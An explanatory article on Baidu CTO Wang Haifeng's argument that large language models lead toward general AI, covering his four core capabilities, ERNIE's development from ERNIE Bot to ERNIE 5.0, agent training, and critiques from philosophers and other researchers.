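# Wang Haifeng on general artificial intelligence and what large models can do

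## Wang Haifeng's role at Baidu and his statements up to the end of 2023

Wang Haifeng (王海峰) is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief technology officer of Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine. Since 2023 he has argued in public that large models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Baidu's own chatbot ERNIE Bot (文心一言), lead toward general artificial intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. One reason he gives is that the same methods work on many different tasks. Another is that the models have four basic capabilities (understanding, generation, reasoning and memory), which he regards as the foundation of the rest.

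Wang's field is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. According to his official Baidu biography, *Haifeng Wang*, he took all three of his degrees at the Harbin Institute of Technology and was chief research scientist at Toshiba's R&D Center before he joined Baidu in 2010. He oversaw the core search products from 2014 to 2017 and became CTO in May 2019, filling a post that had been empty for nine years, according to *Baidu Names New Tech Chief After Nine Years Without CTO* (Ye and Teng, 2019). He is a former president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in his field, and was the first Chinese president in its fifty-year history, according to *Baidu Names AI Chief Wang Haifeng as New CTO* (Liao, 2019).

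### The post he holds today

Wang was still CTO in August 2026, but by then he was no longer in the reporting line for ERNIE (文心), Baidu's family of large models. On 25 November 2025 Baidu announced two new large-model departments (Pandaily, *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO*, 2025). Wu Tian took charge of general-purpose foundation models, and Jia Lei took charge of applied models, which Baidu tunes for particular products. Both reported directly to Robin Li (李彦宏), Baidu's founder and chief executive. Wang continued to chair the Technical Strategy Committee.

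In *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*, a commentary for the business outlet EqualOcean, 王 (2026) concludes that Wang Haifeng's reach had shrunk even though he was still CTO, committee chair and head of Baidu Research in August 2026. It had begun to shrink earlier. Wang also led the AI Cloud Group until May 2022, when Li handed it to Shen Dou, according to TechNode's *Baidu adjusts leadership to prioritize AI and cloud business* (2022).

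The model departments have kept changing since. In May 2026 Baidu put a model committee above both departments, again reporting to Li. In July Sun Tianxiang, a 29-year-old from Fudan University who had led the development of MOSS, an open-source chatbot model, joined to run foundation models. Wu had left that job in May for a post at Baidu Research, and *吴甜已离职，百度基础模型进展持续推进* (可, 2026) reported that she had left the company by late October. At Baidu's annual conference on 12 November 2026, Jia presented two new ERNIE models and Li explained the strategy behind them. *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型* (赵, 2026) does not mention Wang, but the omission proves little because the article is a short news item about two products.

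王 suggests that Li took direct control of the models because Wang could do the technical job but it didn't bring in enough revenue. This is a commentator's guess at Li's thinking, and part of it comes from an unnamed industry insider. In 雷峰网's *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人*, someone inside Baidu instead blames the training data. Baidu had counted the text from its search engine and publishing platform as an asset, but that text may have become a burden once the company tried to push ERNIE to a higher level. Both explanations could be true. Baidu did face competitive pressure. 王 cites a ranking for June 2026 in which ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million monthly users and ERNIE was missing from China's ten most-used AI apps.

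The date of the reorganisation is useful for interpreting Wang's speeches. When he spoke in 2023, his team had built ERNIE Bot and Baidu was trying to find customers for it. He knew the system first-hand and had an obvious interest in how people saw it.

### What a large model is, and what Baidu adds to it

A large model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers feed it enormous amounts of text instead of writing rules of grammar into it. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeats this process an enormous number of times.

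There is a standard measure of how well this has gone. If the model gave the words of a test passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were picking among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. As parameters and training data increase, perplexity falls in a predictable way, and Shu, Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Models*, take this to imply better performance on language tasks generally. This is the scaling law, and it is the main reason companies kept building bigger models. (One of the colleagues is Sun Tianxiang, who would later take over Baidu's foundation models.)

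After this first stage, called pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. 环球网's *百度CTO王海峰:知识增强大语言模型具备人工智能的四项基础能力* (2023), a Chinese news site's report of a speech Wang gave in September 2023, outlines how Baidu turned such a model into a chatbot. Baidu followed pre-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of its answers guide further training. It also used prompting, or carefully worded instructions. These methods were common among chatbot developers by then. Wang presented three kinds of "enhancement" as Baidu's advantages, those of knowledge, retrieval and dialogue.

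Knowledge enhancement (知识增强) means giving the model organised facts as well as running text. Baidu used the idea before it had a chatbot. When it trained the first ERNIE model in 2019, it hid whole names and phrases in a sentence, where other developers hid single characters or fragments. A model can complete a half-visible name from spelling alone, but to fill in the missing name of a province from the name of its capital, it needs something like the fact itself. By 2023 the ambition was much larger, and Wang spoke of ERNIE Bot learning from several trillion pieces of data and several hundred billion pieces of knowledge. The report doesn't make clear what counts as one piece of knowledge, so the second number is hard to interpret.

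Retrieval augmentation (检索增强) happens later, when someone asks a question. The system searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the question, and the model uses those passages to write its answer. The model's parameters don't change. A model whose training ended in spring can therefore answer a question about the summer if the search finds the right page, but a wrong page can just as easily introduce an error. A search company has an advantage here, and the Baidu Search plug-in for ERNIE Bot was meant to supply such accurate, current information.

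### How he described AI before the chatbots

In *A Chinese Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier interview with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, Wang agreed that the trends in WIPO's study of AI patents and papers matched what he saw in the industry. He said that machine learning techniques, especially deep learning, had made significant progress. He named computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing as "functional applications" already in practical use.

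The interview most likely dates from around the beginning of 2019. In it, Wang comments on a study in the WIPO Technology Trends series. WIPO scheduled the first instalment of that series for 31 January 2019, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2019).

Wang's answer lists vision, speech and language separately, each with its own uses, and mentions no single system that does all three. This is limited evidence of how he saw AI, because WIPO's question already used those categories and a polite interviewee will usually follow them. That same year, 2019, however, Wang was already saying that deep learning had strong generality, as 环球网 reported four years later. He meant that deep learning had become standardised, automated and modular, like mass production, and could therefore spread from one industry to another. He used the word "generality" well before ERNIE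 Bot, but to describe a way of producing AI, not yet to make an argument about machines with general intelligence.

Large models had a modest place in Baidu's public forecasts before the chatbot came out. In January 2023 Baidu Research published its ten technology trends for the year, reproduced in Tsinghua University's *Baidu Research Unveils Top 10 Tech Trends for 2023*. The list includes "big models" alongside autonomous driving, quantum computing, sustainability and other trends. Wang commented that AI's core technologies were getting easier to apply and more effective, and that "the world is ready for historic change". His wording suggests that he meant the spread of AI through the economy.

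### From ERNIE Bot to ERNIE 4.0

Li presented ERNIE Bot, whose development Wang had led, in Beijing on 16 March 2023. Fortune reported that the debut wiped $3 billion off Baidu's market value. Baidu opened the chatbot to the public on 31 August and said it answered 33.42 million questions on the first day.

Three weeks later, on 21 September, Wang connected all this to general AI in a speech on the technology ecosystem of AI and its industrial model. He gave it at an engineering conference at Tsinghua University, which the minister of science and technology attended. According to 环球网's paraphrase, he said that AI's many typical abilities, such as creative writing, programming, solving problems and planning, all depend in different proportions on four core ones: understanding, generation, logic and memory. The stronger these four are, he argued, the closer a system is to general artificial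 intelligence. Large language models have all four, so in his view they bring the first light of dawn (曙光) for its development.

He illustrated the dependence with an exam question. A system has to understand the question, draw on what it remembers, work through the logic and write out an answer, so a single task uses all four abilities. This is a reasonable analysis of problem-solving, but it gives weaker support to the inference about general AI. "The stronger, the closer" implies progress but not how much remains, and a system could have all four abilities to some degree and still be very far from general AI. One example also doesn't establish that four is the right number. "Dawn" is a suitably careful word for what the argument can support, since it implies that general AI is coming without specifying when.

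Wang came closer to offering evidence in the speech when he compared Chinese-only and multilingual models. He said that with equal amounts of training data and equal numbers of parameters, a model trained only on Chinese is better at generation but worse at understanding and logic. If that is right, the four capabilities are distinct, because a change in the training data can raise one and lower another. The report gives no scores and doesn't describe the tests, so this remains an observation from the head of the team that built the model.

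Most of the speech was about industry, and only a small part made the case for general AI. Wang proposed that large models should develop the way chip-making did, with a few companies acting as foundries. Those with the best algorithms, computing power and data would handle the complicated work of production, and everyone else would build on the result through a platform. Baidu was offering itself as such a company. According to the report, ERNIE 3.5, the model then behind the chatbot, surpassed ChatGPT in several public evaluations, including ones from People's Data and Xinhuanet, both part of the state media. The claim to an advantage in data now looks the least credible, given what 雷峰网's source said three years later about the quality of Baidu's training data.

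English versions usually give the third item on the list as "reasoning", which would be 推理 in Chinese, but the word in the September speech is 逻辑, "logic". The difference is smaller than it looks, because Wang uses the compound 逻辑推理, "logical reasoning", when he explains how Baidu improved this ability. Baidu's methods included building special training data for logic and combining neural networks with symbolic ones. A practical reason to avoid 推理 on its own is that engineers also use it for inference, the running of a finished model. It has that sense elsewhere in the same report, where ERNIE's 推理 speed, meaning how fast it produces output, is more than thirty times what it was. It is unclear whether this ambiguity influenced Wang's choice of word.

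Wang had linked the four capabilities to general AI by his speech of 21 September at the latest, but it is unclear whether he had done so before. He had earlier opportunities that year, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in May and at Baidu's developer conferences, and the argument seems developed enough in the September speech that it would not be surprising if he had already made it. It is also unclear whether he came up with the list himself. It may have come from his team or from preparations for the next model.

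Baidu launched that model, ERNIE 4.0, on 17 October 2023, less than four weeks after the Tsinghua speech. Li presented the four capabilities on Wang's list in turn, with a demonstration of each. Wang said the model had improved by almost 30% since testing began in September. A gain of that size within weeks would be striking, but people outside the company can't compare the figure with another model's score without knowing what test it is based on.

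## The 2024 argument that large models lead toward general AI

On 14 June 2024, eight months after the launch of ERNIE 4.0, Wang made his case more fully in a keynote at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference, the annual meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI* (2024) summarizes the talk in English but does not give his exact words. He now grouped his reasons under generality, meaning that one technology works across many tasks, languages and kinds of data, and comprehensiveness, meaning that one system has the whole range of abilities that intelligence needs.

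### From hand-written rules to one model for many tasks

Wang divided the history of AI into four stages. In the first, people wrote the rules by hand. In the second, statistical programs learned from data. In the third, deep learning let one neural network design serve many different problems. In the current stage of large models, the trained models themselves have become more uniform and easier to reuse.

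In translation, for example, linguists who had written rules by hand for a Chinese–English system had to redo much of the work for Chinese–French. A statistical program could learn either pair from translated texts, but it would have been of little use for face recognition. With deep learning, engineers in translation and face recognition could use similar networks, but each group still trained its own. With a large model, they can share the trained network too.

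Wang's example came from his own field, language processing. Older systems needed separate programs to split a Chinese sentence into words (written Chinese has no spaces between them), work out its grammar, translate it, answer questions about it or hold a conversation. A single large language model now does all of these tasks. Wang added that the same models work in many human languages and connect human language with formal languages, such as programming code, and with perception.

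This history is accurate in outline, but the example slightly exaggerates the gain in breadth. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory wanted sentences split into words for its own sake. Engineers did it because the translation program needed it, so several of the "tasks" that large models absorbed were stages of one task. The jump from translation to writing code is much better evidence of generality. But four stages of increasing generality don't show how many more there will be, or whether the last of them is general intelligence.

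### Four capabilities and their combinations

On comprehensiveness, Wang returned to the four capabilities he had named in 2023: understanding, generation, reasoning and memory. He added decision-making to the abilities he said depend on these four.

A small programming job, which isn't Wang's example, shows how this might work. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a program that calculates a class's average exam mark, leaving out anyone who missed the exam. Three of the five students scored 80, 70 and 66, and the other two were absent.

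The system first has to understand that an absent student is different from one who scored zero. It uses memory to recall the programming language's commands and keep track of the teacher's request. It reasons that it should add up the marks and divide by the number of students who sat the exam, then generates the code. Suppose the first version mistakenly divides by five and prints 43.2. The system has to understand that output, reason that an average can't be lower than the lowest mark, and trace the error to the wrong divisor. It then generates a corrected line, and the program divides 216 by 3 and prints 72.

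Nearly everything here fits under one of the four headings, which supports Wang's claim. Two steps are harder to place. One is running the program, which a separate tool, the code interpreter, does in Baidu's own coding agent. The other is deciding that the answer was worth checking. That decision could count as reasoning, but if the four headings can be stretched to cover anything, the claim that every ability combines them can never be wrong and stops being informative.

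### How the claim changed between speeches

Wang repeated the argument at the World Science and Development Forum, held in Beijing from 22 to 24 October 2024. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Insights from Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng* (2024), another condensed English summary, he now listed four ways large models are becoming more general: across tasks, languages, modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images) and scenarios (the settings in which people use them).

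The claim about the four capabilities also looks stronger in 2024. In September 2023 Wang had said that creation, programming and the other higher abilities depend on the four to differing degrees. In the June 2024 summary the four "underpin" the higher abilities, and in the October one the higher abilities are "essentially combinations" of them. Calling them combinations is a much stronger claim because it implies that they need nothing beyond the four, whereas an ability that only depends on the four may need something else as well. The change is weak evidence of a shift in Wang's view, though, because both 2024 versions are English condensations and an editor could have introduced the difference.

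At the Zhongguancun Forum on 29 March 2025, Wang said that the word "generative" describes the algorithm and doesn't mark the limit of what such systems can do, giving thinking and memory as examples. This clears up an ambiguity in his list of four capabilities, which includes generation. Everything a language model produces is generated, even a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question, but generation can also mean a skill that a model can have more or less of, like writing well. Wang's list uses the second sense. People who say that a generative model can only generate are using the first, but how a system produces its output doesn't show what it had to work out to produce it.

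### The mass production of models

In the keynote, Wang also compared AI with three earlier industrial revolutions, in machinery, electricity and information technology. He said each brought standardisation, automation and modularity. He had seen the same features in deep learning since 2019, and now saw them in the platforms engineers use to build large models. He concluded that AI is entering mass production, which in his view speeds the arrival of general AI.

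Wang had explained the three terms in a September 2023 speech at Tsinghua, which 环球网 reported. Standardisation means that the same software and models run on many kinds of chip, so customers have less to adapt. Automation covers the steps from training a model to deploying it. Modularity means a library of ready-made models that companies can use. Baidu's product for this is PaddlePaddle (飞桨), its open-source platform for building neural networks.

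Wang backed the claim with efficiency figures, but the English summary of the keynote conflates two of them. It presents Baidu's effective training rate of 98.8% as a 5.1-fold increase, which would mean the rate had once been about 19%. Huanqiu's *王海峰称百度500万AI人才培养目标已提前达成* (2024), from the same news site's coverage of a speech two months earlier, gives the two figures separately. The effective training rate averaged 98.8% over a week. Training efficiency was 5.1 times what it had been when ERNIE Bot launched in March 2023, and inference had reached 105 times its level at launch.

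In November 2023 Wang put the effective training rate at over 98%, training efficiency at 3.6 times the launch level and inference at more than 50 times, according to 环球网. Over the next five months the effective training rate barely moved while training efficiency rose by about 40%, which confirms that the two measures are different. An effective training rate usually means the share of scheduled time that machines spend training rather than standing idle or recovering from a fault. It can't go above 100%, so by late 2023 Baidu had almost no room left to raise it.

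These are large improvements, even allowing for a baseline that is a chatbot in its first month. If the 5.1 figure means that the same training run takes 5.1 times less work, a 51-day run would take ten days, and Baidu's team could try five ideas in the time it once spent on one. That is the most plausible way for mass production to bring general AI closer, but it works only if some of those ideas are good, because training a model faster does not in itself make it more capable. The inference figure has even less to do with intelligence, because part of Baidu's gain came from compressing models, which makes their answers faster and cheaper to produce, though they may be no better than before.

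The platform's growth is also hard to interpret. Between September 2023 and April 2024, Baidu's count of developers rose more than 60%, from 8 million to 12.95 million, but the number of models they had built rose only about 12%, from 800,000 to 895,000. Perhaps the newcomers were reusing existing models, which would fit Wang's idea of a modular industry, or perhaps many signed up and built nothing.

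### Whether the list is complete and its members distinct

Wang hasn't always used the same list. In a talk in Zhuhai in spring 2023, he looked forward to large language models that could understand, reason and create, and that had logic and emotions, according to 环球网. By September he had combined logic and reasoning into one capability, made creation dependent on the others, added memory and dropped emotion. Wang may have meant the spring list as rhetoric rather than theory. Still, it changed so much in six months that it looks more like a useful way of sorting abilities than a discovery about what intelligence is made of.

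The list could also include learning from experience. Retrieval lets a model look up a new fact, but it doesn't make the model better at the kind of task in which the fact came up. "Memory" could be stretched to include this kind of learning, but a model can remember yesterday's mistake without becoming a better programmer. Physical action could be added too, at least by anyone who counts handling objects as part of intelligence.

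Wang's comparison of Chinese-only and multilingual models, in which understanding fell along with logic, had already suggested that understanding, generation, logic and memory are distinct abilities. His November 2023 account of ERNIE 4.0 adds to that evidence. Understanding and generation had improved by similar amounts, while logic had improved nearly three times as much as understanding, and memory more than twice as much. Understanding moved with logic in the first case and with generation in the second, so no two of the three moved together both times, as one would expect if they are different abilities.

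But the reports don't include Baidu's scoring method for any of this, and comparisons between gains depend heavily on the scale. A model that starts at 95% on a test of understanding can gain at most 5 points, while one that starts at 40% on a logic test can gain up to 60. Logic could then "improve three times as much" because it had more room to improve.

The four abilities depend on one another, even if tests can distinguish them. A system can't reason about a question it has misunderstood, and it can't understand a long document if it has forgotten the beginning. Wang's argument can work even if the abilities aren't fully independent, but only if improvements in each carry over to tasks that use them all.

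### Whether good parts make a reliable whole

The composition claim is weakest here. A system can have every ability a job requires and still fail, because it has to use those abilities correctly many times in a row.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Wang's, shows how much this matters. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and one failure spoils the result, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time would therefore complete a 20-step job correctly only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so about 82% of the time.

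Language models of the period made this sort of slip. In *ChatGPT等语言大模型到底做对了什么?* (2025), a paper on what language models get right, the linguist Yuan Yulin describes asking a small version of ChatGPT whether k is more common as the first or third letter of English words. The model understood the question and correctly chose third, but one of its examples was wrong. It offered "baker", "baking" and "fork", and the k in "fork" is the fourth letter.

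In real work, the chance of success can be higher than the formula gives, because a worker can check for mistakes and fix them. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a check finds and repairs four out of every five failures, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%. The chance of completing all 20 steps then rises from 36% to 82%. A check of this kind saved the program in the class average example. It is therefore rather awkward that checking one's own work has no clear place on Wang's list.

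The arithmetic also supports part of Wang's argument. Raising the reliability of each step by four percentage points more than doubles the success rate of the whole job. If stronger basic capabilities make each step more reliable, modest progress on the four could produce a seemingly sudden improvement on long tasks. This fits his claim that the stronger these capabilities are, the closer AI is to being general. It gives less support to his claim about combinations, because the steps may require more than those four capabilities.

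### What "general" means

Wang's argument needs both of his criteria, generality and comprehensiveness. The same word, 通用 ("general"), appears in the term for general AI and in his phrase for the generality of the technology, but a technology can be general without being intelligent. Electricity, for example, is about as general as a technology can be. Showing that large models are useful everywhere would therefore prove only that they are a general-purpose technology, so the argument that they lead toward general intelligence also depends on their comprehensiveness.

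In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, a philosophical paper on the word "general", Yan Hongxiu (2024) distinguishes two possible meanings. The first contrasts general AI with systems confined to one field. Yan argues that the most important requirements in this sense are planning as a whole and performing across every domain. The second meaning is that the AI resembles human intelligence, in which case Yan thinks its designers should treat intelligence as a whole and also consider human biology. Wang's generality is closer to the first meaning, though working on many tasks is much less than working in every domain. His four capabilities fit the second poorly because they divide intelligence into parts, which Yan wants to avoid.

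Yan also asks for metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, and for practical intelligence such as common sense. Metacognition would cover the decision to check an average that looks too low, so the philosophical objection and the arithmetic of long tasks concern the same gap. Wang could answer, perhaps rightly, that metacognition is just reasoning applied to oneself. But a system can be good at finding errors when asked and poor at noticing when it should look for them, and a list with one entry for both abilities doesn't help engineers tell which one to fix.

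Another philosopher, Duan Weiwen, is closer to Wang's optimism. In *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建*, Duan (2024) holds that generative AI built on language models has approached human-level intelligence and made general AI more attainable. Duan describes the result as a synthetic intelligence based on human data. This gives a different explanation of why one model can do so much. The model learned from human writing, which covers nearly everything people do.

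Three weeks after Wang's keynote, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, raised a sharper challenge. He argued that the path to general AI has two dimensions, breadth and specialist skill (Zheng, 2024, *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*). The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo had specialist skill without breadth. Zhou said large models had gained breadth but were finding it hard to improve in specialist fields, and needed increasing amounts of energy and data. He wanted models that generalise widely and also outperform 90% of human professionals.

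Wang's two criteria are how many places the technology works in and how many kinds of ability it has. Both are about breadth, and neither sets a standard for how good the system must be. Zhou's 90% may be arbitrary, but someone could test a model against it.

Events soon weakened Zhou's other point, that specialist skill was hard to add. Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. According to Yuan, it scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. As Wang's account would lead one to expect, problem solving improved greatly when the developers strengthened reasoning.

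Yuan also provides the best defence of the idea that a system trained on language could become general. For the opposing case, Yuan describes a 2024 neuroscience review by Fedorenko and colleagues, who found that the brain's language network is mostly inactive during other kinds of thinking, and that people who have lost their language to brain damage can still reason. The AI researcher Yann LeCun endorsed the review. He has long argued that language models are the wrong route to general AI because they don't understand the world that language describes.

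Yuan accepts the neuroscience but denies that it settles the question. Even if people use language only to communicate, what they communicate contains a lot of knowledge about the world. Yuan took the first 500 sentences containing the word "table" (桌子) from a large collection of Chinese texts and picked out 33. From those alone, a reader could learn what tables are made of, what shapes they come in, that people eat and write at them, that hitting your head on one hurts, and that a vase on top will smash if the table is knocked. A model predicts the next word in millions of such sentences better if it learns these facts. Generating the right word can require knowing how tables behave, so Wang has good grounds for saying that "generative" describes only the algorithm.

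Experiments can show how much a model learns this way. Yuan cites a test by Ruoyao Wang and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 predicted how everyday actions, such as boiling water, would change the state of a simulated world. It was right only about 60% of the time. LeCun took this as support for the view that language models lack a model of the world, while others replied that 60% accuracy without special training shows that they have a partial one. At that accuracy, even a five-step plan would nearly always go wrong, so in 2024 a partial model of the world was still far from what planning requires. But the result covers only one model at one time, and it does not suggest a limit on how accurate models can become.

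Yuan concedes that much human knowledge is never put into words, and therefore considers it especially important to train on video and other media alongside text.

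## Agents and multimodal models in his account, 2024 to 2026

At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 27 April 2024, seven weeks before the June keynote, Wang described AI agents that check their own work and called agents a crucial direction for large models. An agent is a system that plans a task and carries it out over several steps, using tools where needed. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Discusses Latest Advances in Large Models* (2024), a condensed English summary, Wang said that Baidu builds an agent by giving a foundation model extra training in "thinking". The resulting "thinking model" can learn how a tool works by reading a manual, and then use the tool.

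A language model produces only text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model can also read the tool's manual as text, so, as with retrieval, it can use a tool that didn't exist when its training ended. This extends the generality Wang claims for large models, because one model can do jobs that need a database, a calculator or a search engine.

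### Three steps of training in "thinking"

Wang named three training steps. To see what each one does, suppose a shop owner has a spreadsheet of the year's sales and asks an agent which month brought in the most money. (The example isn't Wang's.)

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on the thinking process, using worked examples that include the intermediate steps as well as the answer. An example for the shop would note that each row is one sale, and that the agent has to group the sales by month, add them up and compare the totals. The model learns to imitate steps like these, but it may not choose the best step in a situation the examples didn't cover.

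Preference learning for decisions deals with that. The agent could estimate the answer by reading down the column, write a program to add up the figures, or ask the owner whether refunds count. Trainers compare such options and mark the better one. In a common version of the method, which may not be Baidu's, each option gets a score r, and the probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training first fits the scores to people's recorded choices, then makes the model more likely to pick high-scoring options.

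The last step is reinforcement learning with reflection on results. The model attempts whole tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good outcomes. For example, the shop's program might crash because someone typed a price as "1,200 yuan" instead of a plain number. Training rewards an agent that reads the error message, fixes the problem and runs the program again, but not one that hands over a broken result.

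If Baidu gave reflection its own training step, its foundation model presumably didn't reflect well enough without one. That fits Wang's 2023 statement that higher abilities depend on the four basic ones better than it fits the later claim that higher abilities are combinations of those four.

An unsigned introduction to ERNIE agent technology, which China Daily (2024) published for the World Internet Conference that December, describes the same three steps. It compares the method to slow, deliberate human thinking and credits the agent with understanding, planning, "rethinking" and "evolving". "Evolving" is the least clear of these. According to the introduction, agents will keep learning in their environment, but the three training steps explain only how they learn before they start work. An agent might save notes and read them next time without any change to the model, or Baidu might retrain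 the model on records of the agent's work.

Baidu also uses the word "agent" loosely. One agent described in the introduction teaches farmers about planting, which a chatbot that knows farming well could do without planning.

### The code agent, Comate and Miaoda

Wang's own example in April 2024 was a code agent. The user describes a job in ordinary language, the thinking model works out what it involves and writes the code, and a code interpreter runs it and returns the result or an error message. For the shop owner, the advantage is that the program adds up the hundreds of figures, so the answer no longer depends on whether a language model can do so by predicting the next word.

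Wang said that ERNIE had learned both human language and code from its training data, and that this bridges the gap between thinking and execution. He concluded that a code agent lets anyone do what only programmers could do before. That is fair for a question about monthly sales, but less convincing for software that other people will rely on. The interpreter catches a crash, but a program that counts refunds as sales will run without errors and give the wrong answer, and someone who can't read the code may never find out.

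Wang described Comate, Baidu's code assistant for professional programmers, as an AI colleague. It began as a tool that suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject. On 28 June 2024 Chen Yang, a Baidu vice-president, gave it the Chinese name 文心快码 and announced usage figures, according to an account reposted by the security company Chaitin (2024). Programmers at Baidu were accepting 46% of Comate's suggestions, and it was generating 29% of new code. They were submitting 35% more code in the same time, but Baidu put the overall gain in development efficiency at just over 14%. Programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and fix it, so a tool can write a large share of the code and save a much smaller share of the work.

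AI was generating 45% of Baidu's new code by September 2025, according to a company press release (Baidu, 2025). In the same release, Baidu also announced Comate 3.5S, which creates several agents that work together on a complex task. By then the assistant had become a code agent too. Baidu promised that the assistant would make one developer as productive as a whole team, but gave no measurement to support this.

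Miaoda (秒哒) applies the same idea for people who can't program. A user describes an app, and several agents share the work of building it. Li introduced it at Baidu's annual conference in November 2024, so the launch is better attributed to the company than to Wang. Dividing the work can improve reliability if one agent tests what another writes. The benefit is smaller if all the agents run on the same model, because they may misread the request in the same way.

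### ERNIE X1 and X1.1

Baidu released ERNIE X1 on 16 March 2025. The model writes out its reasoning and works much like R1, a model from China's DeepSeek that rivalled the best chatbots at a fraction of their development cost, as Fortune (2025) reported. Baidu also promoted X1's ability to use tools. X1 is recognisably the thinking model Wang had described eleven months earlier.

He had described it before OpenAI released o1, but Baidu released its own reasoning model, X1, after both o1 and R1. Having the idea early gave the company no visible lead, and Fortune described X1 as an apparent attempt to regain momentum.

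Wang presented the next version, X1.1, at Baidu's developer conference on 9 September 2025. According to 青山 (2025), in *百度宣布文心X1.1深度思考模型上线 事实性比文心X1提升34.8%*, he said that X1 came from further training of ERNIE 4.5 and that X1.1 mainly used "iterative hybrid reinforcement learning". "Hybrid" means that the model was trained on general tasks and agent tasks together, and "iterative" refers to repeated self-distillation, in which a model produces training data for its own next round. This greatly reduces the amount of training data people have to write, but it works only if developers can filter out bad answers.

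He announced gains over X1 of 34.8% in factual accuracy, 12.5% in following instructions and 9.6% in agent tasks. Deep News' *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng* (2025) links each gain to a different form of reinforcement learning. To improve factual accuracy, Baidu checked whether answers were consistent with known information. To improve instruction following, it used validators, which test whether an answer did what the user asked. A validator for "answer in under 100 words" only has to count the words. For agent tasks, the model practised over several rounds with a "chain of thought" and a "chain of action", meaning sequences of reasoning steps and actions.

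All three figures compare X1.1 with Baidu's own model from six months earlier, and it is unclear what the percentages are percentages of. If X1 got 60% of factual questions right, a 34.8% rise in its score would bring X1.1 to about 81%, while a 34.8% fall in its errors would bring it to about 74%. The claims about competitors are even vaguer. Baidu's press release put X1.1 ahead of an updated DeepSeek R1 and level with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without naming the benchmarks. 青山's article repeats the comparison but doesn't clearly attribute it to Wang.

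Agent tasks showed the smallest gain of the three. If small improvements in each step can add up to a big improvement in long tasks, one might have expected them to show the largest. The three tests probably use different scales, so this is only weak evidence against Wang's view that stronger basic capabilities carry over to complex work, but it does not support the idea that they carry over automatically.

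### From joined models to one model

In 2024 Wang also counted the spread of large models across modalities as part of their growing generality. His claim covers what the models can handle but not how engineers should build them, and there are two quite different ways to do that.

One way to build a multimodal model is to train a language model on text and a vision model on pictures, then join them. The vision model, called an encoder, turns a photograph into lists of numbers, and further training teaches the language model to use those numbers much as it uses words. This is cheaper because it reuses existing models. But the language model learns about objects such as tables and vases entirely from text before it is given any images, and it can't use any detail that the encoder drops.

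The other way is to train one network on every kind of data from the start. Baidu (2025) presented ERNIE 4.5 as its first "native" multimodal model, though in practice it fell somewhere between the two approaches. ERNIE 4.5 is a mixture of experts, a network with many sub-networks ("experts") and a router that sends each piece of data to a few of them. Baidu trained it on text and images together, but its largest version has 64 experts for text and 64 for vision, according to the model card, Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT* (2025). Text and images share the other parameters. TechNode (2025) reported that the aim was to improve reasoning about images without making the model worse at text.

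ERNIE 5.0 removed the partition. Baidu released a preview on 13 November 2025, twelve days before it moved its model departments under Li. According to *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model turns everything into tokens, the small units that it reads and predicts, and its task is always to predict the next group of tokens. It predicts a coarse version of an image first and then finer ones. It does the same for video, frame by frame, and handles sound in steps of 0.08 seconds. All the data goes through one router to one pool of experts.

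The team then looked at which experts the model used. Some were active for every kind of data, but others specialised in one kind without being assigned to it. To measure overlap between two kinds of data, the team took the busiest quarter of experts for each and divided the number in both groups by the number in either. If two groups of 16 had 8 experts in common, the overlap would be 8/24, or a third. The overlap between text and images grew in the deeper layers, which the team interprets as a shift from the surface features of each kind of data towards shared meaning. This is better evidence for Wang's kind of generality than a list of tasks, because it suggests that one system reuses some of what it has learned across kinds of data.

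The overlap in experts between understanding images and generating them stayed relatively low, which fits Wang's decision to list understanding and generation separately. Unlike his earlier comparisons of test scores, this overlap doesn't depend on how hard each test was. But the model's design affects it, since ERNIE 5.0 generates a picture in stages of increasing resolution, which may require different experts for purely technical reasons.

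The model is not completely unified, because a separately trained "refiner" adds fine detail to its pictures and videos. On a test of synthetic speech, ERNIE 5.0 had a word error rate of 1.35% in Chinese, against 0.71% for the specialist system CosyVoice 3. In English the gap was small, 1.54% against 1.45%, and ERNIE beat every other specialist system in the comparison. These results still lend a little support to Zhou Bowen's complaint that general models struggle to match specialists.

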